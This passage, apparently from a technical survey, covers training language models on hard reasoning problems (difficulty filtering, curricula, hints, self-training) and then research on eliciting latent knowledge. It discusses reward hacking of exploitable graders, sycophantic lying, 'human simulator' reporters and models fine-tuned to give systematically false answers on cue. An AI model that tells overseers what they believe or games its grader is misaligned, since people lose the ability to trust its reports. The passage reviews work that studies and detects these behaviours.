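Progress on a hard problem also tends to be slow at first and then sudden. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Zhu who wrote the thesis on label noise) studied these jumps in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on a fixed set of 1,024 problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of a fixed number of attempts was correct. In one set of runs, an average of 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved. So a first success often doesn't last, probably because a problem with a low pass rate can be solved by luck in one check and missed in the next.

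### Choosing problems of intermediate difficulty

Useful groups are most common near a pass rate of 50%, so developers usually select problems that the model solves some of the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) did this throughout training. At each step, the model attempted each problem 16 times, and the researchers discarded problems whose pass rate fell outside a chosen range. They drew new problems until they had 16 to train on. The table shows the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics tests.

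| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3% |
| Above 0% and below 100% | 27.3% |
| 10–90% | 28.4% |
| 20–80% | 29.8% |
| 30–70% | 30.1% |
| 40–60% | 29.9% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping only problems with pass rates of 30–70% raised the average score from 39.6% to 41.8%. The narrowest range, 40–60%, took many more attempts to find enough problems, so training was slower overall.

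Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Bae and colleagues removed only the problems with no successful attempts, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 26.3% to 24.9%, although those problems have no effect on training. The steady improvement as the range narrows is more convincing than any single comparison.

Filtering problems by pass rate during training also raises the difficulty automatically. As the model improves, problems it used to solve half the time become too easy, and harder ones replace them. Bae and colleagues kept problems with pass rates of 20–80%. Filtering during training gave an average score of 29.8%, while filtering once before training gave 26.3% or 28.4%, depending on which model they used to measure difficulty.

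They also give a theoretical argument for a pass rate of 50%. Suppose training penalises the model for moving away from its initial state, with a penalty of strength $\beta$. The KL divergence between the initial model and the best one under this penalty is

$$\ln\!\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}.$$

Bae and colleagues state that this is always at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, which is largest at 50%, but at $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$ the divergence is 0.120, below their minimum of 0.125. Their expression is a good approximation only when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is 4.3 for a pass rate of 50% and 6.7 for 10%, so the harder problem leaves more room for improvement. The case for intermediate problems therefore rests mainly on the number of useful groups and on the experiments.

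### Easy-to-hard schedules

A developer can also plan the increase in difficulty in advance. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, sorted problems into four levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and compared several schedules for GRPO. In their Gaussian schedule, the chance of drawing a problem from level $k$ at step $t$ of $T$ is proportional to

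$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_t - (k-1))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = 3\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{b}.$$

The position $x_t$ moves from the trivial level at 0 to the hard level at 3. A smaller $b$ makes it leave the easy levels sooner, and a larger $\sigma$ mixes the levels more. With $b = \sigma = 0.5$, the shares are:

| Training completed | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
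| 25% | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| 50% | 0% | 6% | 77% | 17% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 88% |

They tested the schedules on MATH, on Countdown and on Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Here is the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard problems:

| Training | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard problems only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
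| All levels, mixed at random | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level after another | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Gradual shift (cosine schedule) | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian schedule, three settings | 2.0–32.9% | 17.1–41.0% | 46.7–48.7% |

On Blocksworld, training on hard problems alone achieved nothing, because the model never solved one. It needed the trivial problems to start learning. On MATH, where the model could already solve some hard problems, the schedule made little difference as long as training covered all the levels. Mordig and colleagues similarly found no schedule consistently better than random order.

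The Gaussian schedule's results depend heavily on its settings. The best setting for Blocksworld gave only 18.9% on Countdown, while the best one for Countdown gave 10.5% on Blocksworld. In their main comparison, Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three settings for each task, a choice a developer couldn't make without reliable answers to hard problems.

Parashar and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a schedule can need fewer training samples than learning the hard task directly. In their three-stage example, each stage needs about half as many samples as the next, so the first two together need 0.77 times as many as the last, and the whole schedule needs 1.77 times as many. The schedule needs slightly fewer samples than direct training if direct training would take 1.8 times as many as the last stage, but the figure of 1.8 is an assumption, and the conclusion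 depends on it.

Order can matter more when the stages differ in form as well as difficulty. Training on graphs before ordinary language helped Lin and colleagues' model with planning tasks written in ordinary language. With the order reversed, the model scored only 43.1% on those tasks, compared with 69.8% after training on ordinary language alone. It is probably safer to finish with problems like the ones the model will face.

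### Training on the hardest examples

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) recommend spending a limited labelling budget on the hardest examples. They had each model attempt every GSM8K training problem five times, then trained it with GRPO on a tenth of the problems, chosen by pass rate or at random. The table shows the gain in accuracy on the GSM8K test and the share of training steps whose group of eight attempts was useful.

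| Model | Gain, easiest | Gain, random | Gain, hardest | Useful groups, easiest | Useful groups, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 4% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 8% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 7% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 21% | 55% |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems worked best for every model, but a random tenth came within one to five points. The main lesson is to avoid problems that the model already solves almost every time. The paper's headline gain of up to 47% is larger than any in its tables.

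The model sometimes solved even the hardest tenth of problems. Between 30% and 55% of the groups from that tenth were useful, which would be impossible if the model always failed. A steady pass rate of 5% would make 34% of groups useful. Five attempts at a problem are also too few to show that the model never solves it. Some early failures may have causes other than difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-4B failed more than three quarters of its attempts on 409 of 1,000 school arithmetic problems, which suggests trouble with the answer format or length limit.

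This largely reconciles Pikus and colleagues with Parashar and colleagues. Hard examples are the most useful if the model sometimes solves them and useless if it never does. The two teams also measured different things. Pikus and colleagues mostly tested on problems of all difficulties, so *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* cites their work as evidence of generalisation from hard to easy problems. Their only test on much harder problems used 15 AIME questions. The share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, a difference of one question.

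The method also saves fewer labels than it seems to, because choosing the hardest tenth by pass rate requires correct answers for the whole collection. A developer could instead label the problems on which the model's attempts disagree, although that would miss problems where the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

### Getting a first success

If the model never solves a problem, the developer can show it part of a solution. *POPE* uses this method on problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 128 times. For each problem, the researchers took a solution from a person or another reliable source and looked for the shortest opening that let the model finish correctly at least once. They then trained the model with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without these hints.

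The table shows the results on the 256 hard training problems and on HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest that wasn't part of the training data. Pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt.

| Training | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 | HMMT, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% | 53.0% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% | 63.8% |
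| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% | 60.1% |
| Hard with hints and 1,000 easy problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% | 70.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% | 48.1% |

The scores on the hard problems could partly reflect memorised answers, because the model had trained on those problems. Hints also improved the HMMT scores, which are better evidence. The same solutions were far more useful as hints than as text to imitate, so a developer who can obtain only a few expert solutions to hard problems may get more from them by using them as hints.

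In training without hints, adding 1,000 easy problems reduced pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. *POPE* attributes this to ray interference, in which training concentrates on problems where the model already earns rewards and neglects the others. Hints prevented most of the drop by helping the model earn rewards on the hard problems too.

A model that learns to solve problems with hints may still fail without them. When the researchers told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint, it did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them. They suggest that going back over the hint helps the model learn to reach the same point by itself.

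Longer hints make the model more likely to succeed but leave it less to learn. In *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), the average success rate on hard MATH problems rose from 9.1% without a hint to 79.0% with the complete solution in the prompt. Given the complete solution, the model mostly has to follow or copy it.

A developer who has only the final answer can use it as the hint. Lin and colleagues did this with a method called STaR. The model made four attempts at each problem, and the researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer. When all four failed, they showed the model the answer and had it write the reasoning. This can produce false reasoning that still reaches the right answer, so the method suits problems whose steps a program or person can check.

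A language model can also get its first successes from a different model. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, trained small neural networks to play games by trial and error, because such networks can play far more games than a language model can with the same amount of computation. They then turned the networks' games into text and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on them. Its Sudoku score rose from 0 to 0.29, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.97. This approach needs a program that can simulate the task, which usually doesn't exist for medical diagnosis, for example.

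Zhu and colleagues' method gives different penalties to failed attempts, so that a group with no successes still affects training. It requires neither solutions nor another model. They found that the model's uncertainty in the first fifth of a failed attempt, relative to the whole attempt, was higher on problems it later solved. Their method gives larger penalties to attempts where this relative uncertainty is higher, on the theory that the model is easier to redirect where it is still undecided.

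### Self-training

All these reinforcement learning methods need some way to recognise a correct answer. Self-training replaces this with the model's own answers, on the assumption that a model trained up to one level is usually right at the next. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used this procedure:

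1. Train a model on correctly labelled problems up to a chosen difficulty.
2. Have it answer slightly harder problems.
3. Discard answers that are likely to be wrong.
4. Continue training on the original data and the remaining answers, with half of the examples coming from the newest level.
5. Raise the difficulty and repeat.

They mostly used a model with only 14 million parameters and no pretraining. Each round typically added 50,000 new problems.

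| Task | Correct labels up to | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits written in reverse | 16 digits | None | Nearly perfect up to 100 digits |
| Copying a string of digits | 10 digits | None | Perfect beyond 120 digits |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | Over 98% correct up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | Length and voting | Nearly perfect up to 9 × 9 digits |
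| Finding a path through a maze | 9 moves | Voting | Continued to work up to 30 moves |

Length filtering removes answers that are much shorter than the longest ones in the same batch. It works because a model given an unusually long problem often drops digits or skips steps, which shortens the answer. For voting, Lee and colleagues trained several copies of the model from different random starting points and kept only the answers that most or all of them agreed on.

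Five copies were right 31% of the time on average when multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, but answers shared by at least four of them were right 93.3% of the time. Wrong answers to a long multiplication rarely match by chance. The filter probably discards most of the problems, though. If the copies were independent and each was right 31% of the time, at least four would be right on only 3.5% of problems. A program can generate more multiplications to make up for this, but a developer with a few thousand research problems could be left with too few.

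On mazes, agreement between three copies worked about as well as a program that checked the path. Checking that every move was legal was much more useful than checking only that the path ended in the right place.

Lee and colleagues cut the number of rounds needed to reach 10 × 10 multiplication from 41 to 19 by adding several difficulty levels at once when the model was ready. But they judged readiness by the model's true accuracy, which a developer can't measure without correct answers.

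These tasks suit self-training unusually well because their difficulty is easy to measure and a longer problem mostly repeats the steps of a shorter one. Lee and colleagues note that a model trained on multiplication without written steps does poorly even on problems slightly harder than those it trained on, so self-training can't start.

### How errors accumulate

The model's mistakes become training labels and cause more mistakes in the next round, which Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche. Without filtering, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds, and accuracy on 6 × 6 multiplication was 13.7% after seven.

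A simple invented model shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1% of answers at each new level are wrong even if all earlier labels were right. Suppose also that every wrong label in the training data causes 1.5 wrong answers at the next level. The error rate in round $r+1$ is then

$$e_{r+1} = 1\% + 1.5\,s\,e_r,$$

where $s$ is the share of wrong answers that pass the filter. The second column below has no filter, so $s = 1$. In the third, a filter removes 80% of the wrong answers, so $s = 0.2$. The last column uses the same filter, but a tenth of the new errors follow a pattern that it never detects. All the figures are error rates before filtering, and they ignore the small change in the total number of answers.

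| Round | No filter | Filter | Filter that misses a systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 20.8% | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 49.3% | 1.4% | 6.2% |

An imperfect filter can keep errors under control if $1.5\,s$ is below 1. In the last column, the overall error rate looks harmless for several rounds, although the undetected error grows by more than half each round. Voting can't remove such an error if every copy of the model makes it.

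Lee and colleagues tested how many errors training could tolerate by adding wrong answers to the reverse-addition data. Replacing answers with random numbers did less damage than dropping or slightly changing the last few digits, as the model's own mistakes tend to do. The model tolerated more errors when the researchers added them in round 20 than in round 5. It tended to memorise its past mistakes, but could still do well on harder problems if there weren't too many mistakes.

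More data of the same quality doesn't solve the problem. When a model was right less than 98% of the time at the new level, training on more of its answers made it worse.

### Wrong rewards and majority votes

Wrong reference answers affect reinforcement learning differently from fine-tuning. If the model almost never gives the wrong reference answer to an open-ended mathematics problem, all eight attempts score zero and the error has no effect on the model. If the wrong answer is a mistake the model makes 40% of the time, 98% of groups have mixed scores, so GRPO learns from them and makes the mistake more common. Random errors therefore mostly waste computation, while systematic errors make the model worse. Selecting problems with apparent pass rates of 30–70% would remove most of the random errors but keep this systematic one.

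A grader that sometimes accepts flawed attempts does the most harm on the hardest problems. This table assumes that the grader accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the flawed ones:

| True pass rate | Share of rewarded attempts that are flawed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0% | 100% |

On a problem the model never solves, 34% of groups would still contain a rewarded attempt. GRPO also gives rare successes more weight. A rewarded attempt has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one in a group of eight, compared with 1 if half the group is rewarded. Raising the difficulty gradually helps because it keeps genuine successes much more common than the grader's mistakes. It won't protect against a grader that the model can learn to exploit, as in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments.

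A developer with no reference answers can reward attempts that agree with the most common answer. Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, two are correct and one gives a different wrong answer. The five matching attempts each get an advantage of 0.77, and the two correct ones each get −1.29, so training makes the correct answer less common. The same rule would have helped if the correct answer had been the most common one.

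A majority-vote reward therefore reinforces errors when the majority answer is wrong, as it was on most of Yue and Qu's hard geometry problems. Voting worked better for Lee and colleagues, partly because they kept only answers with strong agreement. A developer could apply the same rule to rewards, and use audited problems to check how often strongly agreed answers are right at each level of difficulty.

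### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. The second effect is called sharpening. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@$k$ before and after training. Sharpening raises pass@1 but may leave pass@$k$ unchanged for large $k$, or lower it if the model tries fewer approaches. A new ability should raise pass@$k$ however large $k$ is.

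Some of *POPE*'s results look like sharpening. Adding 1,000 easy problems to the hard ones, without hints, raised pass@1 on HMMT from 31.0% to 37.0% but lowered pass@16 from 63.8% to 60.1%. In Wang and colleagues' Sudoku experiments, reinforcement learning also seems to build on what the model already knows. They describe it as activating rules the model had learned from the small networks' games.

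Other results suggest that models gain new abilities. With hints, pass@16 on *POPE*'s hard problems rose from 7.4% to 42.5%. Parashar and colleagues report that models trained with their schedules beat the original models even at higher values of $k$. Zhu and colleagues' method raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on the 2024 AIME and 6.6 points on the 2025 AIME, but each contest has only 30 questions, so the gains amount to three questions in 2024 and two in 2025.

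Sixteen attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. A problem with a pass rate of 0.5% has a pass@16 of only 8%, but a pass@1,024 of 99%. If training raises its pass rate to 15%, its pass@16 rises to 93%, even though the model could already solve it before training. Even 128 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.5% pass rate on a problem will fail 128 times in a row more than half the time. *POPE* retested its model before training, and the model solved some of the supposedly unsolvable problems.

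Lee and colleagues' addition results are harder to explain as sharpening, because their small model had no pretraining and was given correct labels only for numbers of up to 16 digits. They used self-training, not reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a model can extend a procedure far beyond its labelled examples. It doesn't show that a model can discover a new procedure, because adding 100-digit numbers uses the same steps as adding 16-digit ones.

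Raising a pass rate from 0.5% to 15% is valuable to a developer whatever the explanation. The dispute matters more for problems that require knowledge the model lacks. *POPE* acknowledges that hints may not be enough for these, and that the model may have to train directly on the solutions.

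## Testing for errors when hard answers cannot be checked

A model can learn the wrong rule even when every label below the difficulty cutoff is correct. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents $p$ for which he thought $2^p - 1$ was prime. Suppose a developer uses the list to label training questions.

| Exponent $p$ | Is $2^p - 1$ prime? | On Mersenne's list? |
|---|---|---|
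| 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | No | No |
| 31 | Yes | Yes |
| 61 | Yes | No |
| 67 | No | Yes |

The list is right about every exponent up to 31, so a developer who puts the cutoff there has no wrong labels to correct or remove. But the rules "say whether the number is prime" and "say whether Mersenne thought it was prime" fit those labels equally well. A model that learns the second rule gets everything right in training, then gives wrong answers for 61 and 67.

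### What easy labels leave open

Write $T$ for the rule "say what is true", $B$ for "say what the labeller believes" and $D$ for the training labels. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(B)}.$$

If the two rules agree on every easy example, the middle ratio is 1 however many easy examples there are, so the odds after training are the same as before. Training a neural network isn't exactly Bayesian updating, but the conclusion still holds because both rules have the same loss on the training data. Which one the model learns therefore depends on tendencies it already had.

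A single systematic error in the labels can change the outcome. Suppose the odds start at 20 to 1 in favour of the rule "say what is true" over "say what the labeller believes", and each rule gives a 1% chance to a label that contradicts it. One wrong label that matches the labeller's belief multiplies those odds by 0.01/0.99, which makes them about 5 to 1 in favour of the belief rule. A correct label on a question that the labeller would get wrong has the opposite effect. But such labels usually come from better experts, so the rule "say what the better experts believe" still fits all of them.

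In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about what is really happening, using only situations simple enough for people to understand. The developers hope to get a direct translator, which reports what the system knows, but they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. The two have the same training loss when the labels are correct, and any mistake by the human labellers favours the simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates that a human simulator asked for a profound new insight would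 only tell people what they already believed.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the argument into a theorem. In their example, a model answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind but have no measurements of sunshine. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about the model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem leaves open how often training would produce an honest model in practice, and whether methods that examine the model's internal state could do better.

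### Is truth the simpler rule?

The usual reply is that truth is simpler, or more prominent in the model's internal state, than any person's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. A model that predicts the world well must already represent what is happening, and reporting that directly might be easier than simulating a person.

If the system's internal model of the world is very different from a human one, translating between them could take far more computation than predicting what a person would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* consider this case and show that rewarding the reporter for more varied answers doesn't solve it. A reporter that predicts what a person would say can vary its answers by picking at random among the situations that the person would consider possible.

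Experiments suggest that language models represent truth prominently, but not as a single rule. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, using five kinds of truth, including facts, definitions and logic. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model first answers a question one way, then switches to a wrong answer after reading that a user with relevant expertise believes it. The AUC for sycophantic lying was about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

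Training a pretrained model to be a chatbot seems to make this worse. Probes trained on several kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 in two pretrained Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in their chatbot versions.

A probe trained on all the kinds of example together, including sycophantic ones, worked well on all of them. The information is therefore present, but finding it took labelled examples in which the truth differs from the user's belief. A developer can make such examples from easy questions by adding a false belief to the prompt. This separates truth from beliefs that somebody states, but not from a misconception that all the labellers share and nobody mentions.

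### Truth probes on harder questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, report some of the best evidence that truth probes generalise. They trained probes on simple statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes also distinguished right from wrong answers on MMLU and TriviaQA. They generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

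Bao and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 20 times and kept only the answers that a probe classified as true. Accuracy rose from 55.3% for all answers to 64.1% for those kept. The probe kept 80% of the answers, which implies that it removed about 35% of the wrong ones and 7% of the right ones.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B but succeeded on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, so more capable models may represent truth more consistently. However, Bao and colleagues warn that their probes probably capture an overlap between truth and widely accepted human beliefs. Their test questions can't separate the two, because people already know the answers.

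Problems that need more steps are a tougher test. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied the number of steps while keeping the subject the same. An easy statement was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A harder one listed five cities. On the harder statements, a probe trained on the easy ones had an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on harder ones. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums.

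This may explain why Bao and colleagues' results look much better. An MMLU question can be obscure but still take only one step to answer. Poulis and colleagues tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their harder statements were also longer, so length could account for part of the drop.

### Models trained to err on cue

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a probe can recover the truth from a model that answers falsely. The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, a model given Bob's name was trained to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions,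 then tested them on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions.

| Probe | AUC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained to reproduce Bob's answers | 0.53 |
| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.79 |
| Trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts | 0.87 |

The best method recovered 75% of the gap between Bob and Alice, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training ones. So the truth was still available inside the model while it gave Bob's answers.

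Probes on the middle layers usually continued to track the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. Both fit Alice's easy questions perfectly, so the earlier problem of telling truth from belief also arises inside the model.

Mallen and colleagues also gave the models an advantage by fine-tuning them on Alice's correct answers at every level of difficulty, which a developer couldn't do for unsolved problems. The experiment shows that a model can keep a representation of the truth while outputting something else, but not that it would form one for questions whose true answers never appeared in its training.

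### Elicitation without labels

Another way to avoid copying the labellers is to use no labels. In unsupervised elicitation, the developer trains a model to do a task using only what the model already represents. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (a different paper from the automated search for weak-to-strong methods), do this with internal coherence maximization. The method searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score

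$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - (\text{number of contradictions}).$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. The penalty for contradictions prevents trivial solutions, such as labelling everything true. The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or changes one label at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the resulting labels.

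| Task | Accuracy without labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% with correct labels |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% with correct labels |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% with human labels |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% with correct labels |

People got only about 60% right on the blog posts, so the method found something other than human judgement on that task. The result on common misconceptions is also encouraging, although the model could have learned from corrections in its pretraining data, which cover most well-known misconceptions.

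The method finds whatever concept is most prominent, which may not be the one the developer wants. When Wen and colleagues tested it on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. If a shared human belief were more prominent than the truth, labels based on that belief would also predict one another well and contain few contradictions.

### Stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when conditions are less favourable. They compared prompts and probes on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, without letting the models reason in writing first. One probe learned only from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also tried two ways of mixing those easy labels with unlabelled questions from the target task:

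- Train a single probe to get the easy labels right and give consistent answers to the unlabelled questions.
- Combine 128 or 256 probes found without labels, weighting each by its AUC on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

In the tests of prominent but irrelevant features, the models had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt included a professor's opinion, which was right half the time, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when the tense was changed. On political claims, the researchers prompted for factual accuracy, but nearly every method's answers matched the politics of the claim more closely than whether it was true. The only exceptions were ensembles built from principal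 components, the directions in which the model's internal state varies most.

Dangerous examples are often rare, so unbalanced data is a problem. Many unsupervised probes take the model's state after "Yes" and its state after "No", subtract the average of each, and compare the results. If all the training examples are safe, the right answer is always the same, so subtracting the averages can also remove the information about truth. Canavan and colleagues tested this by using such probes to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones.

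The remaining test mixed mathematics questions with political opinions that have no objectively right answer. A good method gives the opinions middling scores. The measure was relative confidence, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from variation among the mathematics questions. It is near 100% if the opinions all get similar, middling scores, and 50% if the opinions and the mathematics questions have the same distribution of scores.

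| Test | Probe trained on number comparisons | Mixed methods |
|---|---|---|
| True or false political claims | Followed politics more than truth | Only the ensemble of principal components followed truth more |
| Malicious commands, with 99–100% safe training data | AUC 0.87 (70B) and 0.67 (8B) | AUC at most 0.75 |
| Mathematics and political opinions | Relative confidence below 60% | Relative confidence below 60% |

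The easy-trained probe did well on commands partly because it never used the unbalanced data. The dataset may also have helped, because a probe could partly separate safe from malicious sequences by style. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

If the average score was the same for opinions and mathematics, a relative confidence below 60% means the mathematics scores were at most about 1.2 times as spread out as the opinion scores. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in a post about the paper that one prompting method marked every politically liberal opinion as correct.

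Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and that mixing mathematics with politics is unrealistic. But they used correct labels to choose the layer for the probes and to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true", so a developer without labels might do worse. They think the main danger is that failures like these would go unnoticed, because nobody would have the answers needed to detect them.

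### A test with a planted error

A developer can look for such failures on a stand-in task where they know the true answers but hide them during training. Anthropic's Alignment Science team recommends adding systematic errors to a correct training signal, making sure the model understands them, training on the flawed signal and scoring the model against the original. For a method that trains only on easy examples, the test could work like this:

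1. **Choose the task.** Pick one with a similar gap between easy and hard problems to the real one. Store the hard answers where the people running the training can't see them.
2. **Plant a belief.** Invent a labeller who, for instance, treats all draws from a bag as independent. This is right if each ball goes back in the bag and wrong otherwise. With three red balls and two blue ones, the chance of drawing two reds without replacement is 3/5 × 2/4 = 30%, but the labeller answers 3/5 × 3/5 = 36%.
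3. **Keep it out of the easy labels.** Use only easy questions in which the balls go back, so that truth and the labeller's belief agree.
4. **Make sure the model understands the belief.** Describe the labeller in the prompt, then check that the model can predict the labeller's wrong answers.
5. **Train and score.** Choose all settings without the hard answers, then report separately on the questions where truth and belief differ.

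For methods that use hard labels, the developer would put the error in those labels instead. Burns and colleagues did something similar when they added a weak teacher model's answer to each question, and their student models copied its mistakes.

The separate score matters because overall accuracy can hide copying. In this invented result, the planted belief affects 100 of 1,000 hard questions.

| | Method A | Method B |
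|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 900 unaffected questions | 880 | 800 |
| Correct on the 100 affected questions | 20 | 80 |
| Gives the labeller's answer on the affected questions | 76 | 5 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 88% |

Method A has the higher overall accuracy, but it copies the labeller on 76% of the questions where copying matters. The developer should also test the model before training, since it may already make the same mistake. They should repeat the test with different planted beliefs, because Canavan and colleagues' results show that a method that ignores a change of tense may still follow a professor's opinion.

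Choosing settings without hard labels is easy to get wrong. Sun and colleagues, for example, decided when to stop training by using validation problems from every level, including hard ones. Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer is a better example to follow. They measured how far each layer's AUC exceeded 0.5 on the kind of question the probe was trained on, then chose the earliest layer where this margin was at least 95% of the best layer's. Wen and colleagues sometimes lowered $\alpha$ when their search was rejecting too many labels, an adjustment that requires no correct answers.

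The test questions should be newer than the training data of every model involved, including any teacher or grader, and the models shouldn't have web access. Otherwise, the models may have already seen the questions, and this contamination can inflate the score. If a model has memorised 30% of the questions and can solve half of the rest, it scores 65% instead of 50%. Comparing scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty can reveal contamination.

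Indirect evidence against contamination is weaker. Wen and colleagues point out that their models scored close to chance before training, which makes contamination less likely, but training could still have led the models to produce answers they had already memorised.

### Auditing the real answers

A stand-in test shows how a method behaves on another task. To find out about the real one, the developer needs experts to check a random sample of the model's answers, without knowing which method produced them. If the true error rate is $e$ and the experts catch every mistake, the chance of finding none in $n$ answers is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate consistent with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

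$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Answers checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If experts check 100 of the model's answers and find no errors, the model could still be wrong up to about 3% of the time, or 300 times in 10,000 answers. This upper limit rises to 4.7% if they find one error and 6.2% if they find two. If each answer needs three referees, as many First Proof solutions did, checking 100 answers takes 300 reviews.

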